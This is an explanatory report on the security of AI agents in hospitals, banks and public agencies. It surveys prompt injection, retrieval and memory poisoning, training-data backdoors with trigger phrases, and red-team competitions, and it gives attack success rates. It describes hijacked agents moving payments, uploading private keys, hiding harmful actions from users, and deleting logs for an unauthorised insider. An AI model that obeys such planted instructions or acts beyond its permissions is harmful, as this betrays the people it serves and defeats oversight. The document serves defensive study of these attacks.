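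The finished model arrives as a set of files, often with loading code and adapters (small add-ons that change its behaviour). Some model repositories include code that runs when someone loads the model, so a hospital that loads a corrupted copy may run the attacker's program inside its own network. A malware scanner might catch that program, but it can't tell whether someone has altered the weights. A cryptographic signature would reveal changes made after the developer signed the files, but according to Batzolis and colleagues, many models reach users without this kind of check.

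Even an authentic model can change before use, because institutions often compress models by storing their weights less precisely (quantization). Batzolis and colleagues cite research in which models that seemed harmless at full precision behaved differently after quantization. A hospital that tests only the original can therefore miss harmful behaviour in the compressed version it uses for patients.

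### While the agent works

Many agents look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The harness searches a document store for passages close in meaning to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. Anyone who can get a document into the store can attack this process, including a supplier who submits an invoice or a patient who uploads a letter. The attacker can write the document to match common questions. For example, a false notice about a supplier's new bank details could misdirect payments by every agent that retrieves it. If the account number is plausible, the notice contains nothing for a content filter to flag. If an agent saves the false details to its memory, they can affect later sessions even after someone removes the document.

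The document search can also leak information without an attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that before the system searches, it should exclude documents the user cannot open, because a check afterwards would still let those documents influence the results.

At the prompting stage, the attacker may be a user with a valid login. Batzolis and colleagues point out that the perimeter has already admitted such users, so the institution needs other controls to restrict them. Attackers also need little technical knowledge of the model. Most attacks in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 papers, worked with black-box access, meaning that the attacker could send input and observe output but not inspect the model.

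Attackers often try to make the model reveal its system prompt. Exposing a password this way would be serious, though exposing general guidance on tone does little harm. Developers should therefore assume that users can read the system prompt, and should keep secrets out of it.

Tool execution gives attackers another way in because the results of each tool call return to the prompt. A coding agent has to read comments, tests, bug reports and build logs to do its job, and strangers may have written any of them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a malicious tool supplier could attract calls by describing its tool well. It also warns that when a system checks permissions only at start-up, an agent can keep using an approval that no longer applies.

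These stages can combine in one attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a document that influences the search, biases a summary, triggers a tool call, and finally hides the evidence in the agent's report. A filter that examines each step separately could let all four through.

### Maintenance and retirement

Once a service is running, perimeter defence keeps out many outsiders but does less to stop insiders. If a hospital logs full prompts, an engineer who reads the logs may see patient records that she could not open in the records system.

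Updates create a further problem because a supplier can change a model's behaviour while the institution's own code stays the same. Batzolis and colleagues treat updates separately from the first delivery because they often install automatically and without review. An institution may therefore be running a different model from the one it tested.

Retiring an agent takes more than switching off the model. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's access, which ends its active session, from removing its identity completely. If an organisation only revokes access, the agent may keep its registration and the trust that other systems place in it, and an attacker who reactivates it would inherit both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a "retired" state that preserves audit records instead of deleting everything. An organisation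 can reconcile the two recommendations by removing every access right but keeping the agent's identifier and logs, so that investigators can still establish what it did.

Deleting what an agent has learned is harder. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) infers from research on memory attacks that removing a source may leave copies, summaries and derived rules that continue to affect decisions. Suppose a benefits agent reads a false fraud report and saves a rule to examine claims from one address more closely. Deleting the report leaves the rule in place, and a replacement agent that inherits the memory will apply it. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that biased decisions and staff dependence on a system can outlast the model or the supplier's contract.

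### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

A program can use its valid credentials to do something for a user who isn't allowed to do it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

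Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to keep them apart. An agent can have the same problem. For example, suppose a caseworker in a benefits office asks an agent to process the day's letters:

1. The harness gives the agent the caseworker's access to the benefits system.
2. The agent reads a letter from a stranger who has no access to that system.
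3. The letter contains an instruction to change the bank account on someone else's claim, and the model generates a tool call that does so.
4. The harness sends the call with the agent's credential.
5. The benefits system confirms that the credential permits changes to payment details and makes the change.

The log records that the agent, acting for this caseworker, changed the account at 10:42 with permission. The entry is accurate, but it would look the same if the caseworker had asked for the change, because the log records whose credential the agent used but not who wrote the text that led to the call.

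Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend tracking both who authorised an action and which untrusted content influenced it. The harness can at least record which documents were in the prompt. That would narrow an investigation but not settle it, because if the agent had read 40 letters, any of them could have influenced the action.

Sometimes the agent can destroy the log as well. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the group of staff allowed to delete logs, but the agent can write to the whole file system, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs.

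Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. The compiler would use the user's token for debugging output and its own for statistics, so a user could no longer overwrite the billing file just by naming it. This works because the programmer knows in advance whose authority each write should use. An agent's developer often doesn't know this, because the model generates each call from a mixture of the user's words and text written by others.

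### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent also needs a way to receive it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Researchers had found this combination many times before he named it, and his article lists cases going back to April 2023 in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others.

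A hospital agent that reads patient records, reads incoming email and sends replies could be tricked into sending records to an attacker. This attack depends on all three abilities. If the agent couldn't read email or other outside text, a stranger couldn't give it instructions. If it couldn't read records, it would have little worth stealing. If it couldn't send anything out, an injected instruction might still spoil a summary, but the attacker would receive nothing. Organisations often end up with all three because each is useful and fairly easy to justify.

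Willison considers the outbound channel the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful, but such channels are easy to overlook. An agent can send data by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by offering a link for the user to click. A list of approved destinations can also fail. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could by default contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. Willison reports that researchers at Prompt Armor got it to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. A perimeter that checked only the destination would have allowed the transfer.

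The trifecta concerns theft, but an agent with no outbound channel can still do harm inside the organisation, for example by removing an allergy from a patient's record. In Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's broader version, the most urgent risks combine untrusted content, private data and external actions of any kind.

### Why a 95% filter is not enough

Willison calls a filter that catches 95% of attacks "a failing grade" in web security. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose attackers email hidden instructions to a hospital agent. The agent would follow 10% of them if they all reached it, and a filter misses 5%. If the two rates are independent, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attempts succeed.

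Each attempt then has a 99.5% chance of failing. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, so the attackers have about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. They would have an even chance after 139 attempts. A much better filter that missed 1% of the instructions would still leave them with a 63% chance over 1,000 attempts.

Multiplying 10% by 5% assumes that the agent is equally likely to follow the instructions the filter misses and those it catches. But an instruction's wording may affect both whether the filter catches it and whether the agent follows it. If the filter misses mostly natural-sounding requests and the agent follows 40% of those, the success rate is 2% instead of 0.5%. It could be as high as 5% if the agent followed everything that got through, or lower than 0.5% if the filter misses mainly garbled text that the agent can't follow either.

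The calculation for 1,000 attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If an attacker sends the same email 1,000 times and the system always responds identically, that amounts to one attempt with a 0.5% chance of success. A more capable attacker would change the wording after each failure. Willison rejects even a 99% filter because an attacker looking for the gap will find it and can then use it again.

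David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their approach, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the hospital blocked the attackers after 50 attempts, their chance of success would fall to about 22% under the original assumptions.

Attacks can still succeed against a model that blocked every attempt in a test. Willison reports that in a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code, its coding agent. He wants more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, 720 failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, attackers would have about a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

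### What one successful attack can reach

The size of a breach depends on what the agent can read, not on how likely the breach is. Suppose a successful attacker can extract everything the hospital agent can read. One successful attack then exposes a million patients if the agent's credential opens all of the hospital's one million records, but only one patient if it opens just the record of the patient the clinician is seeing.

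With a 0.5% success rate, the attackers would expect five successes in 1,000 attempts. The restricted agent would therefore lose about five records on average, and at most 1,000. To reduce the unrestricted agent's average loss to five records by filtering alone, the hospital would need a filter that missed only about one instruction in 20 million.

Real losses from the unrestricted agent might be smaller, because someone could notice a million records leaving the network. But the restriction limits the loss even if nobody notices. It works only if the records system enforces it and the clinician's session determines the current patient. If the model selects the patient, an attacker can use an injected instruction to make it select a different one. The hospital also has to restrict changes, since altering a single prescription could kill someone.

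David C favours a stricter rule, which he credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to patient records. The rule is sound but awkward for hospitals, because patients often email questions that staff can answer only by opening a record. Once the hospital had confirmed who sent the email, the agent could open that patient's record and would have no reason to open anyone else's.

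### How much of this is ordinary software security

Any security team would recognise much of this analysis. The Australian Signals Directorate argues that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should protect them within their existing security frameworks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise trace many failures to old problems such as excessive privilege and insufficient logging. Hardy described the confused deputy decades before large-model agents existed.

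The objection holds for credentials, patching and suppliers. A stolen key is dangerous whether it belongs to an agent or a payroll program, and least privilege limits the damage either way. A known flaw in the harness's code needs a patch like any other. Institutions also have to check where a model came from and who can update it, as they would with other software, although nobody can review a model's weights the way a programmer reviews code.

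Data can act as an instruction to a large model. In a conventional program, this is a bug that a programmer can remove, as with the database attacks that David C compares with prompt injection. But people use large models because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and they can also follow instructions in a stranger's text.

Shahriar and colleagues classify about half of the attacks in their survey as specific to agents, and about two in five as attacks on the underlying model that carry over to agents or become worse in them. Testing the model alone would therefore miss many of these attacks. The survey compares agents with bare models, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would be new to a conventional security team.

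Organisations have long dealt with people who mistake data for instructions. Fraudsters email clerks false payment requests, and banks respond with spending limits and second signatures. The same precautions make sense for agents. But a clerk who receives an odd request can phone a colleague, and a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Many institutions run the same model, so wording that works against one agent may work against thousands.

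David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, a database attack that peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Organisations that deploy agents may never get a comparable fix, so they need to limit in advance what an agent can do when an injection succeeds.

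## What experiments show about attacks

How strictly an organisation needs to limit its agents depends partly on how often attacks work. Researchers test this by corrupting a model's training data or by placing hostile text where a simulated agent will read it. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal in the test. Published rates run from below 1% to above 90%, and much of that range comes from differences in test design. Several well-known figures are also dated, because they describe models from 2024 and early 2025 that suppliers have since replaced.

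### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few hostile pages can affect a model trained on a very large amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the model's weights). The larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared.

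The attack failed with 100 malicious documents in the training text but worked with 250 at every model size tested, so larger models were no harder to attack. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

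Few banks or hospitals train a model from scratch, but many train a purchased model further on their own examples. Souly and colleagues also poisoned this later training in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. An institution therefore can't rely on a large volume of good examples to cancel out a few bad ones.

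These results have limits. Models with 13 billion parameters are small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than sending out patient records when triggered. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get a developer to collect them. Most importantly, they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the alignment training that a commercial model receives. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

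In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models still matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would have missed the problem.

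An attacker who can alter a finished model doesn't need to change its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers inserted false biomedical claims into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, and tested the method on 1,025 such claims. The model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital could face this attack if it downloaded a tampered copy of a model.

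These experiments show that a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has not been poisoned. They don't show that anyone has poisoned a model in use at a hospital, because the researchers corrupted their own copies. Showing that would require evidence from the hospital's model itself, such as a trigger that changes its behaviour or false documents in its training data.

### NIST's 11% and 81%

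Attacks on a running agent are easier to test because researchers can change the text it reads without retraining the model. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published two widely quoted figures from such a test in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The test used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing malicious instructions to do something else.

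In tests on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, the strongest attack already included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The difference between the two rates reflects the new attacks, not a change of model or defences.

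The team developed its attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and measured them on others it had held back. The 81% is more convincing as a result, because the attacks weren't just tuned to the test tasks. They also worked in the other three environments. CAISI added some more serious goals, including running a malicious program and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and often succeeded with those too.

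Both numbers are for older models, but they still show that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail. AgentDojo's original attacks now rarely work on leading models, so results from them are even less informative than before.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a laboratory can employ. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a competition that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models from that spring, in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants succeeded against every model on every type of target behaviour.

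Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the goal was a prohibited action, at 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct ones. Participants chose their own targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The result is still worrying for organisations whose agents read outside documents, because the more successful attack doesn't require a login.

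Gray Swan then held a competition devoted to indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it made the agent take a harmful action and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would have seen an ordinary list of urgent emails and missed the deadline.

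CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports 8,648 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. These differences did not consistently follow the models' general capability, so a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on ordinary tasks will also resist injection.

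The two competitions differ too much for the fall from 27.1% to single figures to establish rapid progress. They used different scenarios and models, and the later one required concealment. It also counted every attempt, whereas the earlier percentages count user sessions. Dziemian and colleagues found better evidence of improvement when they reran 2,679 attacks that had worked in the later competition. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

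In the same experiment, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models mostly failed against the strongest. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a model that is hard to attack and expect it to work on many others, including a bank's model that the attacker has never been able to query.

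Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, because a more skilled or patient attacker could succeed more often with the same information.

Gray Swan has continued to run the competition with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds through August 2026.

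### Automated attackers in late 2026

By autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether the problem was solved or people had run out of ideas, these Google DeepMind researchers built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents, which could query the target model up to 320 times in each of 100 synthetic scenarios.

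The table shows how many scenarios the attacker broke when it ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the team's most capable attacker model. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 queries | Scenarios broken within 320 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
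| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks much better than the other models, but the attacker still succeeded in about a third of its scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

The result depended heavily on which model generated the attacks. Attacks generated by the older Gemini Flash models broke none of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 queries. A hospital that had tested its agent with one of those models could have concluded that the agent was safe, and a more capable attacking model would have proved the hospital wrong. A test result can therefore become out of date even if the tested system stays the same.

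The injected goals in these scenarios were mostly harmless. For example, a user asked the agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected text tried to make it also record someone's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model ignores stray instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. A model might refuse an obviously harmful action even after an injection has misled it, so attacks aimed at theft or sabotage could succeed less often. However, many of the most important actions in a bank or benefits office look routine. Changing an account number is harmful only if the wrong person asked for it, so harmless goals are a reasonable stand-in for harmful ones in these settings.

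The team also switched off the protections that Google places around the Gemini models, so the table shows results for the models alone, not for finished products. A separate run tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with those protections on in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A weaker version of the attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries, and a publicly available attack program succeeded in 2. The whole drop from 99% can't be credited to the protections, because the attacking model, the goals and the number of queries also changed.

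### Coding agents and hostile repositories

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested coding agents on 40 realistic software tasks, such as debugging and deploying an application. They planted hostile text where the agents might come across it, including in file names, configuration files and terminal output. In one case, a comment in a script led an agent to upload a private key that gives access to other machines.

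Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded when judged by a language model. The rate was 15.4% when measured by automatic checks of what the agent had done. The judge counted a run as compromised if the injected text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, while the automatic checks looked for specific evidence, such as a changed file or a connection to the attacker's server. The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

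The average is a poor forecast for a coding agent bought today. It includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and a model with 3 billion parameters. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already have successors. Every run also used the same simple harness, which gives the model a single command line. Commercial coding agents provide more structured tools and may behave differently.

No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of its runs. Agents that resisted an attack generally carried on with their work, so developers can't rely on a refusal as a warning that a repository is hostile.

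In the later Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded in 2.51% of attempts on coding agents, 3.13% on agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and 4.82% on agents that called tools such as email or shopping services. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the rate for coding agents may have been lowest because the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, resembled the material that developers use in safety training. The 2.51% rate is compatible with the 19.6% that Nguyen and colleagues measured, because the competition counted all the failed drafts that people tried on the way to a working attack, while Nguyen and colleagues used attacks they had prepared in advance.

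### Medical advice and medical images

Prompt injections led models to give unsafe medical advice in 102 of 108 simulated patient conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) reported these results in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each one three times per model with an injection and three times without.

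The injected text promoted a treatment and, in some scenarios, included invented research to support it. Five of the 12 scenarios promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and the others mostly involved opioids or drugs dangerous in pregnancy. In the most serious case, the injected text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it in each of its three runs, while the other two models recommended it every time.

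Larger models did little better in a small follow-up. The team tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the thalidomide scenario five times each. The attack succeeded all five times against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even five successes out of five are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 48%. The follow-up also covered only one scenario, and all three models now have successors.

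How the attack reached the model matters more than the sample size. In the follow-up, Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had changed the patient's message before it reached the model. The main experiment also inserted the injection into the patient's query. In both cases, the model received the text with the user's authority, whereas an agent that reads a stranger's email receives it as outside material. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a hospital agent would obey an instruction in a referral letter. An attacker who controls the patient's browser could also rewrite the answer on the screen, however well the model resists injection.

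Medical images are a more plausible route into a hospital, since they often arrive from outside clinics. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 on 18 images, each showing a confirmed cancer. They carried out 594 attacks meant to make a model report that the organ was healthy, with the instruction either in the prompt or written into an image. Some of the text in the images was so small or faint that a doctor could easily miss it. The models missed many cancers even without an attack, and all four missed far more with one.

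| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack | Reported attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here is roughly the increase in missed cancers. This sensibly avoids attributing to the attack cancers that the model would have missed anyway, but it understates the attack's effect. GPT-4o found 78% of the cancers without the attack. If the attack caused the whole increase of 67 percentage points, it made the model miss about 86% of the cancers it would otherwise have found.

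Making the text faint to hide it weakened the attack on Claude 3 Opus, whose share of missed cancers fell from 69% to 14%, but GPT-4o remained about as vulnerable. The study used single images instead of full scans, included no healthy patients and had no doctor review the output. A radiologist looking at the same image might well have spotted the tumour. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of cancers, which would have given a hospital good reason not to let them work alone.

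### Finance and public agencies

There is less evidence on financial tasks than the number of tests suggests. AgentDojo includes a simulated bank, where CAISI's new attacks also worked, and both Gray Swan competitions included financial scenarios. But Zou and colleagues group their main results by the kind of violation, and Dziemian and colleagues group theirs by the kind of agent, so neither set of results gives a success rate for attacks involving payments. Tests in a simulated bank also show only whether the agent requests a fraudulent transfer, which a real bank might still stop with a payment limit, a fraud check or a second signature.

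Banks and public agencies also use models to process formal documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a test, using synthetic text, of injections that target compliance documents. The average success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% against three small open-weight models. Organisations that choose a small model to keep confidential files on their own machines may therefore get one that follows planted instructions much more often.

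Averages can also hide a weakness to a particular type of attack. Four types of attack each succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, but the overall average was 10.7%, so at least one other type must have succeeded more often than that.

None of these studies gives an attack success rate for an agent that handles benefit claims or tax records, so until someone tests one, an agency can only use rates from other kinds of work. The tool-using agents in Dziemian and colleagues' study work in shopping, healthcare, finance, home automation and software development, but not public administration. A benefits office could adapt the method fairly easily by placing attacks in letters from invented claimants, giving a test agent the same permissions as the real one, and counting how often a payment goes to the wrong account.

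### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate depends on what the researchers count as one attempt. The studies count attempts too differently for their percentages to be ranked directly.

| Study and target | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zou and colleagues, 22 models | Attempts | About 3.4% |
| Zou and colleagues, 22 models | User sessions | 12.7% |
| Zou and colleagues, 22 models | Target behaviours broken at least once | 100% |
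| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios broken within 320 queries | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 19 models | Runs with a prepared attack | 19.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, three small models | Conversations with an injection | 94.4% |

Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants made about 12,000 attempts and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%). They averaged about 320 attempts per scenario, close to the limit that Kurakin and colleagues set for their automated attacker, which broke 34% of the scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon. The goals and rules were too different to compare the two models, but much of the gap between 0.5% and 34% arises because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of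 scenarios.

The share of scenarios broken at least once rises with the number of attempts. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) handles this well by counting both successful attacks and cases in which at least one attack succeeded, and by giving each type of attack it compares the same number of tries per case. A buyer should ask for both figures and the number of tries per case.

The rate also doesn't measure what a success cost the attacker. Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the earlier competition and less than $5 in the later one. This understates the true cost, since most participants spent time on attempts that earned nothing. Still, someone hoping to redirect a company's payments could afford to spend thousands of times as much on a single attack. Averages also hide differences in skill. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants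 disproportionately influenced the results, and a bank has to worry more about attackers like them than the average participant.

Attack success rates also depend on what researchers count as success. The concealment rule in the later competition excludes attacks in which the agent did the damage but mentioned it afterwards, although reporting a transfer to a fraudster does little to help the customer who lost the money. The more resistant models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action between 1% and 3% of the time, which is higher than the headline rate for Claude Opus 4.5.

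An average success rate also doesn't show how much damage each attack would do. CAISI averaged the success rates of five malicious tasks and got 57%. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The file theft succeeded less often than the average but would do far more damage than the email. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very harmful.

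Most of these tests also start with the hostile text already in front of the model. In an agent that searches a document store or its own memory, the attacker's text first has to be among the passages that the search returns. After the model generates a harmful call, the real system has to accept it. The expected loss from one attack is therefore roughly:

chance that the agent reads the text × chance that the model then makes the harmful call × chance that the system carries it out × size of the loss

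An attack success rate usually measures only the second of these four terms. Suppose two banks each use an agent that reads half of the attackers' messages, and a successful fraud costs £10,000. The first bank's model makes the harmful call 8.5% of the time, but a payment check stops 99% of those calls. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.085 × 0.01 × £10,000, or £4.25 per attack. The second bank's model makes the call 0.5% of the time, but the bank has no payment check, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.005 × 1 × £10,000, or £25 per attack. The second bank loses nearly six times as much even though its model has a far lower attack success rate.

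## Which defences have been tested, and how well they work

An organisation can reduce its expected loss by making a model less likely to request a harmful action, or by making its systems less likely to carry one out. Filters and model training make harmful requests less likely. They depend on a model distinguishing hostile text from ordinary text, so an attacker can keep rewording the text until the model gets it wrong. Structural controls, such as permission checks, limit what the model can do if an attack gets past them. The simplest structural controls are ordinary program code, which returns the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is. Researchers have attacked filters and training much harder than structural controls, so the published success rates for the two aren't directly comparable.

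### Filters and training against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but used known attacks or weak automated ones. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attackers, who took account of each defence and revised their attempts after seeing the results. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

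The type of defence made little difference. Two defences that add wording to the prompt, to mark trusted text or repeat the user's request, let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem.

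These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. Those who faced detectors could see a confidence score after each attempt, and the team assumed plenty of computing power. Someone who emails a hospital gets much less feedback, so 90% isn't a forecast of how many hostile emails would succeed there. But an attacker can often obtain the same detector and practise on it first. In a competition that gave limited feedback, more than 500 human participants collectively broke every scenario in a subset where an automated attacker had succeeded 69% of the time.

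Many of the successful attack texts weren't obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

Filters that don't rely on a model may work better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defensive set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A check in the application's code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. Such a check is easiest to write when the secret has a known form. A hospital could search replies for patient numbers, but it would struggle to write a program that recognises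 every way of describing a diagnosis.

### Injection resistance in the 2026 system cards

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). An attacker's chance of success was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The table also includes a figure for Claude Fable 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

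| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

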